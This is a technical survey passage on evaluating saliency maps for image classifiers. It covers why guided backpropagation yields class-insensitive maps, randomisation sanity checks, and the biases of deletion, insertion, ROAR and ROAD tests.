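Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, ran a photograph through AlexNet once and saved which ReLUs were on, along with the max-pooling switches that the deconvnet also uses. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit of a layer, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. One of their backward rules, which they call DeSaliNet, treats ReLUs the same way guided backpropagation does. The resulting maps barely differed between starting points, especially when the pass started deep in the network. In the last layer each unit stands for a class, so the map for a random class looked much like the map for the predicted one.

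Their explanation is that the starting signal specifies only the class, while the saved records contain detailed information about the image and so dominate the result. They compare the records to the phase of a Fourier transform, which fixes where an image's waves lie but not how strong they are. The image's edges remain visible even when the phase is kept and the strengths are replaced with random numbers.

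The maps were still good at finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed them to GrabCut, a program that separates foreground from background, on 4,276 photographs with known object outlines. With DeSaliNet on VGG-16, the overlap with the true outlines (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 56%, compared with 46% for a blob that was the same for every image. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the classes the network had learned, so a map can mark an object well even when the network has no class for it.

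Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps for different units by eye. In their pictures, the guided backpropagation and vanilla gradient maps both hardly changed from unit to unit. Later measurements found a difference between the two methods.

### Why the backward ReLU brings the image back

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whatever the class, in a certain kind of untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

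Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $v_{ij}^k$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the logit of class $k$. Before overlapping patches are added together, guided backpropagation writes this into patch $j$ of the map:

$$m_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, v_{ij}^k)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0].$$

The proof then goes as follows.

1. With many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the expected value of one term. The weights $v$ and $w$ are independent, so this expected value is a product of two separate ones.
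2. The expected value of $\max(0, v_{ij}^k)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. It is positive and the same for every $k$, so the class drops out at this step.
3. The condition $w_i \cdot y_j > 0$ keeps only filters that point to the same side as the patch. Their sideways parts cancel on average, which leaves $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, y_j / \lVert y_j \rVert$, a vector in the direction of the patch itself.
4. Putting all the patches back in their places and adding them up gives a picture of the input.

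The recovery is approximate even with unlimited filters, because step 3 returns every patch at the same length, however bright it was.

For the vanilla gradient, $v_{ij}^k$ replaces $\max(0, v_{ij}^k)$ in the formula. Because the expected value of $v_{ij}^k$ is zero, the picture disappears and only random noise remains. The backward ReLU therefore causes the difference between the two methods.

A small invented case shows how the backward ReLU pulls the maps of two classes together. The input is $(1, 0)$, and three hidden units are active, with weight vectors $(0.71, -0.71)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The classes send different signals to these units:

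| Class | Signals to the three units | Vanilla gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, −1 | (1, −1.41) | (1.71, −0.71) |
| B | −1, 1, 1 | (1, 1.41) | (1.71, 0.71) |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The vectors for different classes have a similarity of −0.33 with the vanilla gradient and 0.71 with guided backpropagation. The guided vectors are also more similar to the input, at 0.92 compared with 0.58 for the vanilla gradient.

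Real networks have enough filters for this effect because each filter covers only a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer of 3 by 3 colour filters, which have 27 weights each, needs at most about a thousand of them to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer would need vastly more units, because each unit has a weight for every input value. In their experiments, a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. With the image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

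The theorem needs random weights and many filters. Nie and colleagues extend it to deeper random networks by arguing that the signals reaching the first layer are still roughly Gaussian with mean zero. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) later showed that the weights need not be Gaussian as long as every direction is equally likely. In its tests on a randomly weighted VGG-16, a ring-shaped distribution recovered the image as well as a Gaussian one. A uniform distribution over a square, which makes directions towards the corners more likely, did clearly worse.

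### What changes in a trained network

Training gives filters preferred directions, so the theorem no longer applies as it stands. Nie and colleagues instead expect the map to recover only part of the image, because the first layer's edge filters leave out plain areas such as sky, and higher layers remove more patches in the same way.

Their argument that the map still doesn't depend on the class is weaker. They picked two units at random from VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the histograms of their weights were nearly identical. From this they infer that every unit in the layer sends back nearly the same map, so mixing the units differently for each class doesn't change the result. But two units can have the same histogram with the weights in different places, so for trained networks the evidence comes from experiments.

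In one of these, Nie and colleagues made maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much smaller for guided backpropagation than for the vanilla gradient, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. Noise probably widens this gap between the methods, since two noisy maps are far apart pixel by pixel almost regardless of what caused the noise.

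They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The vanilla gradient map changed a lot, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part through the convolutional layers, the guided map lost more and more of the background. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, switching the fully connected layers from random to trained weights barely changed the map. The fully connected layers combine the features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on their weights can't show why one class scored higher than another.

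### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, with random ones, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation between pixel scores and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when the images are identical. They also randomised single layers and ran the test on smaller networks.

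Adebayo and colleagues reported that the vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they randomized the model's weights, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change at any stage.

That result was too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept both methods' maps unchanged when early layers were randomised. In their own runs, randomising VGG-16's last layer still left the guided backpropagation map unchanged. The corrected finding is that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers. This agrees with Nie and colleagues, who found that randomising the first layer alone made the map blurry.

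Sixt and colleagues also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using 200 ImageNet images. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that lose information from later layers, among which they include guided backpropagation. It was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The guided map of a handwritten zero changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation. This failure is milder than the one on later layers.

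Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, which produces similar pictures without any network. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still give guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails sanity checks.

### A proof that covers other methods

Sixt and colleagues proved that some modified backward passes must lose information from later layers. Their proof concerns the $z^+$ rule, which one version of layer-wise relevance propagation uses, and doesn't cover guided backpropagation. Under the $z^+$ rule, each layer passes back only positive contributions, so it multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices generally approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting signal into a multiple of the same vector.

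Repeated multiplication by the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ shows how quickly different signals can come to point in nearly the same direction. The signals $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0. One multiplication turns them into $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, with a similarity of 0.80. The similarity rises to 0.976 after two multiplications and 0.997 after three. Later layers could then change the map's overall scale or sign, but would hardly change its pattern.

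Guided backpropagation keeps negative weights in its matrices, and the ReLU on the backward signal makes the pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues therefore treat its failure as a separate problem and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory, but they still include it in their measurements. They replaced the signal at a late layer with random vectors, ran the backward pass and measured the cosine similarity between the results. It reached at least 0.99 for all the modified rules except DeepLIFT and the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

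### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network marks the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the strokes and not to the blank background. If the maps for the two networks match, the reason may be the images rather than the method.

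They therefore built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of classes that included "espresso" and the other from a group that included "baboon". The label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, the fine-tuned network's guided maps marked only the espresso, while maps from a random network and from the network before fine-tuning marked both photographs.

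The guided map therefore depends on training. But Yona and Greenfeld changed the task the network learned, rather than keeping the network fixed and changing the class to be explained. The new task did not require the network to distinguish baboons from payphones, and its convolutional layers may have stopped responding strongly to either. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' account, in which the trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the map.

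Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the test itself. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that drew random scores and never looked at the network would pass. The vanilla gradient's noise helps it in the same way.

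Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the weights from the top layer down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image, and strong activations tend to dominate the output even under random weights. By their formula, if one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. When they randomised a layer in networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-34, the logits stayed correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

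Zheng and colleagues dispute the part about strong activations. In VGG-16, they started the guided backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. For high layers the two maps were the same, so large activations can't be what keeps the map stable. Randomising the weights in the top layers has little effect on the guided map, but they found that deleting most of those weights removed much of its content.

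Other researchers have tried to fix the test by sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Zheng and colleagues note that these studies give no theoretical analysis of how well such changes work.

These objections weaken the case for preferring noisy methods, but they don't explain why guided maps barely change with the class. Changing the class doesn't alter any weight or activation, so it involves neither an implausible half-random network nor leftover behaviour from the original one. Noise doesn't explain the similarity either, since it can only make two maps less alike.

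### Why a class-blind map can still delete well

Binder and colleagues started from the same conflict between tests. Guided backpropagation did badly in their randomisation tests, but it clearly beat the vanilla gradient and integrated gradients when they removed parts of the image. They removed patches rather than single pixels, taking the 30 with the highest average scores, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, and replacing them with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided backpropagation's advantage over other pixel-level methods therefore doesn't depend entirely on scattered single pixels, though this comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

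Zheng and colleagues attribute the good removal scores to the mechanism that also makes the map insensitive to random weights. A high guided score means that a pixel feeds many active units, so removing it disturbs much of what the network computes, including the score of the predicted class. They conclude that the map shows which information in the input the decision uses. That goes further than their evidence, because a random network's map matches the image even better than a trained network's, and information can reach the later layers without deciding the class.

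On most ImageNet photographs, whether a map depends on the predicted class has little effect on its deletion score. Sixt and colleagues point out that images in the standard datasets contain only one object class, which hides class-blindness. If a photograph contains one dog and the network predicts "dog", a map of whatever object the network responds to is also a reasonable map of the evidence for "dog". The deletion test measures only the probability of "dog", so a map that would have looked the same for "cat" doesn't score worse for it.

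A photograph of a dog and a cat separates the two. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found nearly identical guided maps for the two animals in such a picture. A class-specific deletion test would make one map for each class, remove the top pixels of each map in turn from a fresh copy of the image, and record both logits every time. These invented numbers show what to look for:

| Map that orders the removal | Fall in "dog" logit | Fall in "cat" logit |
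|---|---|---|
| Class-sensitive method, map for "dog" | 7 | 1 |
| Class-sensitive method, map for "cat" | 1 | 6 |
| Class-blind method, map for "dog" | 5 | 4 |
| Class-blind method, map for "cat" | 5 | 4 |

An ordinary deletion test on the predicted class, "dog", would compare only the 7 with the 5, and both methods would look good. The full table shows that the class-blind method removes both animals whichever one the user asks about. To put a number on this, let $D(a, b)$ be the fall in the logit of class $b$ when the map for class $a$ orders the removal. Then

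$$S = \big[D(\text{dog}, \text{dog}) - D(\text{cat}, \text{dog})\big] + \big[D(\text{cat}, \text{cat}) - D(\text{dog}, \text{cat})\big]$$

is 11 for the class-sensitive method and 0 for the class-blind one. Each bracket compares two maps from the same method, which usually scatter their pixels in similar ways. Damage from the pattern of removal should therefore affect both about equally and largely cancel. The test should use logits, because removing the dog could by itself raise the probability of "cat".

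Judging by the experiments on changes of class, guided backpropagation should get a value of $S$ near zero and Grad-CAM a clearly positive one. Guided backpropagation's tiny lead over Grad-CAM in Cooper and colleagues' tests on COCO and VOC, where photographs often contain several objects, fits this expectation. But those tests also differ from the ImageNet ones in other ways. Guided Grad-CAM would probably do well, because its Grad-CAM factor suppresses the wrong animal. Within the dog, though, much of its fine ranking would still come from guided scores that are almost the same for every class.

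## Deletion tests that correct for the mask's own effect

The class-specific test can't correct for the difference in shape between guided backpropagation's masks and Grad-CAM's. Other corrections change the deletion test itself. Researchers have varied the replacement value, retrained the network on masked images, filled the holes from the surrounding pixels, combined two orders of removal, and fine-tuned the network to tolerate masks.

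### Each replacement value has its own best map

Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacement values, including plain colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. They found that the choice of replacement value can change how the methods rank.

They also proved that this happens in a linear model, which has no edge filters for the specks to set off. Let the model be $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and suppose that deleting pixel $i$ changes the output by $c_i$ on average. If the tester deletes all $d$ pixels in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the outputs after each step add up to

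$$d\,f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d-i+1)\, c_{u_i}.$$

The first pixel's change counts $d$ times because it affects every later step, while the last pixel's change counts once. The sum is smallest when the pixels with the most negative changes are deleted first.

If the replacement value is zero, then $c_i = -w_i x_i$, and the best map ranks pixels by $w_i x_i$, the gradient times the input. Integrated gradients from a black image, occlusion and RISE all give this ranking in a linear model, so they are optimal too. If the tester instead adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average change is $c_i = w_i/2$, so the best order depends only on the weights, which vanilla gradient shows.

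Three invented pixels show how far apart the two orders can be:

| Pixel | Value $x_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Change when set to zero | Average change with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | −0.8 | +2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The best order is A, B, C with zero replacement and C, A, B with added noise. Picard and colleagues state the noise result with the largest weight first, which here would be B, A, C. That looks like a sign error, since this noise brightens pixels on average and deleting B first would raise the output. Noise that darkened pixels would make B, A, C the best order, but with either kind of noise the order depends only on the weights.

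A linear model has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gives the same scores as vanilla gradient, and zero replacement puts both at a disadvantage. The result also suggests that disagreement between replacement values isn't always an artefact. Making a pixel black and making it brighter are different changes, and they affect the output differently even when the model is perfectly understood.

### Where on the curve the score comes from

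Picard and colleagues also measured how far the masked images were from the training data, using each image's distance to its nearest training image in the network's own feature space. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it.

This is because a deletion run starts with the real photograph, and most of the area under its curve accumulates before the probability has fallen, while an insertion run starts with an image made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues think this also explains why the insertion ranking on ResNet-50 was much more stable across replacement values, because insertion mainly rewards maps that make the image resemble the training data within a few steps. Stability across replacement values therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is valid.

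This argument favours deletion over insertion, and so favours guided backpropagation, but the distance measure may miss some of the mask's effects. If a masked photograph looks like a crossword puzzle to the network, its features could lie close to those of real crossword puzzles. The distance measure would then classify the image as familiar, even though the mask caused the drop in the "goldfish" score.

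None of the 11 replacement values both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues propose a separate replacement image for each network, optimised so that the activations entering the last layer are zero, and it gave a better trade-off than the existing choices. But it changes only what fills the deleted areas, so deleting thousands of tiny spots would still leave sharp borders around them.

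### Retraining the network on masked images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with unfamiliar images by making them familiar. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
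3. Train new ResNet-50s from random weights on the masked training images, five for each method and level of removal.
4. Measure their accuracy on the masked test images. A lower accuracy counts as a better map.

The case for retraining is strong. Removing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining reduced the loss to 13 percentage points, so most of the original network's 76-point drop was not due to missing usable information.

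Guided backpropagation, vanilla gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, on ImageNet and on datasets of food and birds. None of the three beat a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that uses no network. All three had seemed to work in tests without retraining.

In the supplement, however, Hooker and colleagues report that all three methods did slightly better than random when the scores were squared before ranking. Squaring moves strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The worse-than-random result for guided backpropagation therefore applies to signed scores, and a tester who takes absolute values would get a somewhat better result.

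Averaging the squared scores over 15 noisy copies of the image helped far more. On the bird photographs, the best results in the study came from guided backpropagation maps processed this way or by a closely related procedure. Hooker and colleagues observed that deletions based on these averaged maps seemed to remove whole objects, while those based on the plain maps were spread over the image.

Given that observation, ROAR probably favours solid masks, just as the ordinary deletion test favours scattered ones. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a retrained network can learn to work around scattered holes, but it can't recover an object that has been completely removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR results on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 that fit this explanation. Grad-CAM and two versions of the paper's own method did significantly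 better than the other methods tested, including guided backpropagation. However, scatter can't explain why guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking, because random deletions are scattered too.

### Does ROAR test the right network?

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, while the map is supposed to explain the original one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

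They supported the method with an artificial dataset of 16 features, which all share a source of noise but only four of which contain any information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative features.

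The example can also count against ROAR. The 12 uninformative features measure the shared noise well, and a least-squares model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. If it does, it relies on all 16 features, so its accuracy falls without the 12. The retrained model stays accurate because the four informative features are enough to cancel the noise among themselves. ROAR correctly shows where the information about the label is, but faithfulness concerns what the original model used, and on that the test without retraining may have been closer to the truth.

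### The shape of the mask can give away the class

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) developed this observation into a theory in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the masked image. Then

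$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side is what the masked image reveals about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to measure, is what the remaining pixel values reveal about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the masked image, and it offsets the second. If the replacement value is a recognisable constant, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

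Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, and the tester removes it. A retrained network can then use the position of the hole to classify the picture. If the two sides are equally common and the background reveals nothing, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, and the retrained network can be right every time. ROAR gives this map the worst possible score, although the map marked exactly the right pixels.

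They found significant leakage on real images for popular attribution methods, and guided backpropagation was one of the methods they examined. This is easy to believe because guided backpropagation's top pixels follow the object's edges, so deleting them can leave a grey outline that helps identify the object, such as a goldfish.

A random mask doesn't depend on the image, so it leaks no information about its class. ROAR's comparison with random ranking is therefore biased against guided backpropagation, and the method's loss doesn't show that it picks uninformative pixels. But without knowing the size of the leak on ImageNet, we can't tell whether guided backpropagation would have beaten random ranking in a fair test.

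### Filling the holes from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues' own test, remove and debias (ROAD), is designed to hide the mask. It fills each removed pixel by linear interpolation from its neighbours and adds a little noise. With this filling, retraining no longer significantly changed the results, so ROAD omits it and cuts computation by up to 99%. The rankings also depended less on whether the tester removed the most or the least relevant pixels first.

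Leakage is less of a concern in an ordinary deletion test, because the network was not trained on masked images. Interpolation is still useful there because it removes the false edges that masking creates, such as the outline of a single grey dot in a blue sky.

Picard and colleagues warn that filling in a deleted region can also restore the evidence that was removed. In one of their examples, a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, the tester removes it, and a good inpainting model paints new snow. The probability of "husky" hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a bad score. In another example, one map removed random pixels and another removed a structured area, but a generative model restored much the same picture from both, and the two maps got the same deletion score.

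Interpolation restores scattered pixels especially well because each one still has most of its neighbours. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) includes two controls that show the size of this effect. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the researchers kept only 10% of the pixels and used ROAD to fill in the rest. A small vision transformer still gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6% when the kept pixels were a random scatter, but only 13.5% when they were a solid box in the centre. Keeping the top 10% according to integrated gradients, computed for the same network, gave 28.3%, which is worse than keeping random pixels.

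The same paper reports full ROAD results for two larger vision transformers, in both orders of removal. These are areas under the probability curve, in per cent:

| Map | ViT-B/16, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | ViT-B/16, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | DeiT-III-B/16, most relevant removed first | DeiT-III-B/16, least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
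| Integrated gradients | 51.2 | 83.1 | 61.2 | 85.6 |
| Gradient times input | 55.1 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 81.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 52.7 | 65.8 | 51.6 | 71.1 |
| iGOS++ | 27.4 | 76.2 | 27.9 | 81.8 |
| Extremal perturbations | 44.4 | 70.4 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| LeGrad | 23.2 | 71.3 | 23.7 | 75.6 |

The last three methods tend to produce smoother maps. LeGrad is made for transformers, and the other two search for a mask that changes or preserves the prediction. All three beat the pixel-level gradient maps when the test removes the most relevant pixels first, as deletion tests usually do. Integrated gradients does best on both networks when the test removes the least relevant pixels first. SmoothGrad is an exception to this pattern because it does poorly in both orders.

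The interpolation probably causes much of this swap. When a tester removes the top pixels of a scattered map, ROAD fills most of them back in and the class probability stays high, which counts against the map. When the tester keeps only those pixels, ROAD rebuilds much of the picture from them and the probability again stays high, which counts in the map's favour. Trędowicz and colleagues point to another cause. Maps with negative scores rank evidence against the class lowest, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels first can raise the probability above its original level.

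So ROAD seems to reverse the bias of the ordinary deletion test rather than remove it. This comparison did not include guided backpropagation, which would have been the same as the vanilla gradient on these transformers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applies ROAD to three convolutional networks, but it compares variants of integrated gradients and also omits guided backpropagation. If guided maps behave like other scattered maps, their lead over Grad-CAM should shrink or disappear under ROAD when the top-ranked pixels are removed first.

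### Combining both orders of removal

If each removal order has its own bias, the difference between their scores might be less biased. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed using this difference in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. Their symmetric relevance gain is the area under the curve when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. With a single replacement value, this equals the insertion score minus the deletion score.

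With the subtraction, a random map scores zero on average, because a random order reversed is still random and both areas have the same expected value. The damage that random scatter does to VGG-16 would therefore not raise the map's average score. More generally, if a map's mask pattern lowers both curves by the same amount, the damage cancels.

The two amounts may differ, though. The specks are holes in a real photograph during deletion but fragments on an empty background during insertion, and a network may perform much worse on one than the other.

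For the ResNet-50 scores from Kowsar and colleagues, subtracting deletion from insertion puts Grad-CAM ahead of guided backpropagation, which wins on deletion alone. Grad-CAM gets 0.630 − 0.165 = 0.465 and guided backpropagation gets 0.368 − 0.056 = 0.312. Guided backpropagation's advantage on deletion is less than half its disadvantage on insertion. This is only a rough version of the measure, since the two tests may have used different replacement values. It also gives most of the weight to insertion, which relies more on unfamiliar images.

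Blücher and colleagues found that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value, and they proposed the new measure to fix this. Picard and colleagues tested the measure with 12 methods and 10 replacement values on a ResNet-50, and the ranking was just as unstable. They suspect that the earlier study found stable rankings with the measure because the replacement values it used all removed little information.

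### Fine-tuning the network to accept masks

Another way to make masked images familiar to the network is to fine-tune it once, with masks that don't depend on any attribution map. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune on images with patches missing and then delete a single patch at a time. F-Fidelity, another test from 2024, fine-tunes on random masks. Such masks contain no information about the class, so the network can't learn to predict the class from their shape, as it can in ROAR. All attribution maps are also tested on the same network.

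The choice of training mask still matters because a network trained on images with missing squares has not been trained on images with thousands of missing specks, and vice versa. Comparing guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM this way would require training on both kinds of mask, or using the same removal unit for both maps. Fine-tuning also produces a network that differs somewhat from the one the user wanted to explain, and it may no longer rely on the fragile pixels that the original relied on.

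### From a low score to a faithful map

People often go straight from a low deletion score to the conclusion that a map is faithful. The full argument needs several assumptions in between:

1. The class probability falls quickly when a tester removes the top-ranked pixels.
2. It falls because the image has lost what those pixels showed, and not because of the holes or the replacement value.
3. The network processes the masked image much as it processed the intact one, so its response is a guide to how it reached its original answer.
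4. The lost content was evidence for this class in particular.
5. The low-ranked pixels mattered little.

If all five hold, the map ranks pixels roughly by what the network used. An ordinary deletion test measures only the first. This is how the evidence stands on the others for guided backpropagation:

| Assumption | Tests that bear on it | Evidence for guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| The drop comes from lost content | Random control, other replacement values, ROAD | Doubtful, because random scatter alone does great damage to some networks |
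| The network processes the masked image normally | Distance from the training data, fine-tuning on masks | Better supported for deletion than for insertion, but only on average across methods |
| The content was evidence for this class | Maps for two classes in one photograph | Probably false, because the maps hardly change with the class |
| Low-ranked pixels mattered little | Insertion, symmetric relevance gain | Mixed, with insertion scores often below Grad-CAM's |

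ROAR is hard to place in the table. It tests whether the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks. This is relevant to lost content, but one network can rely on pixels that another doesn't need, so a bad ROAR result is weak evidence against faithfulness to the original network.

None of the five corrections tests whether the deleted content was evidence for the class. Even a perfect version of ROAD would not detect class-blindness in a photograph of a single object. Guided backpropagation therefore needs to pass a separate test for class-blindness as well as a corrected deletion test.

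### Could the score define faithfulness?

One could avoid the argument by defining a faithful map as one that scores well. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) come close to this position in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They assume that faithfulness as measured by insertion and deletion curves is desirable, and conclude that one should then optimise the curves directly.

The paper's method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the maps from the hidden features of the classifier it explains. Each training step keeps only the top $k$ pixels for a randomly chosen $k$, replaces the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the map so that the classifier keeps its original prediction. This trains the map for the insertion test. The paper proves that the insertion curve is equivalent to a deletion curve that removes the least important pixels first. The ordinary deletion test removes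 the most important pixels first, which produces different images, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the insertion score minus the deletion score. They did not include guided backpropagation. Ra-NEM came first on three of four networks, scoring 0.607 on ResNet-50 against 0.568 for RISE. On VGG-16 it came fifth, scoring 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. These results would show which maps are faithful if the score defined faithfulness.

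A problem with this definition is that it depends on the replacement value. In the linear model, the best map for black pixels can be far from the best map for added noise, so a map could only be called faithful with respect to a particular replacement, such as black. On one network, Møller and colleagues found that three methods ranked in the same order with noise, black and blur, so the problem isn't always severe, but Picard and colleagues' larger comparison shows that it often is.

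A single ranking may also be unable to satisfy the definition. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking picks the best set of pixels at every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one. Suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.5 given only pixel A, 0.1 given only B or only C, 0.6 given A and either of the others, and 0.9 given B and C. The best single pixel is A, but the best pair is B and C, so every ranking gets at least one of them wrong. The area under the curve only determines which error is less serious.

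The most serious objection is that a map can score well by exploiting the network's weaknesses. If the deletion score alone defined faithfulness, Elliott and colleagues' ordinary adversarial perturbation would be a more faithful explanation than Grad-CAM's map. Ra-NEM may be less exposed to this problem because it predicts maps for new photographs instead of searching for the best mask on each one. There is also some evidence that optimised masks find real content. When Trędowicz and colleagues fitted masks to a small transformer and kept 10% of the pixels, the correct class retained an average probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on a convolutional network not used in the fitting. But keeping a random scatter of pixels retained 43.9% on the convolutional network, so much of the transfer may come from the interpolation.

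The definition is harmless for someone who only wants to know which pixels to keep so that a classifier still works on a blurred background. They can optimise the score directly, because it measures exactly what they want. For a user who wants to know why the network called the intact photograph a goldfish, the score is only evidence, and a good score is weaker evidence if the method was trained on it.

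## Comparing pixel-level and region-level maps on equal terms

A deletion test that removes single pixels needs a ranking of all 50,176 pixels in the image. Guided backpropagation scores each pixel separately. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 computes only 49 scores and stretches them over the image, so it gives much less information about which pixels to remove first. Several studies have compensated for this difference, either by removing larger pieces of the image or by making the pixel-level map coarser. In the two that compare guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation's lead shrinks, and in one of them it disappears on ResNet-50.

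### One Grad-CAM cell covers 1,024 pixels

For a 224 by 224 image, ResNet-50's last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, about 2% of the image. The order of the pixels inside a cell depends on how the map is enlarged, not on how the network responds to those pixels. Enlargement usually interpolates between cells, so the highest value lies at the centre of the highest-scoring cell and the values fall off towards its neighbours. If the neighbours all have about the same lower score, the first 500 pixels deleted form a rough diamond some 32 pixels across.

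The loss from this depends on how the evidence is distributed in the image. In the hypothetical cases below, the class probability starts at 0.9 and falls in proportion to the evidence removed. Nothing else in the image affects it, and both maps are as good as their resolution allows.

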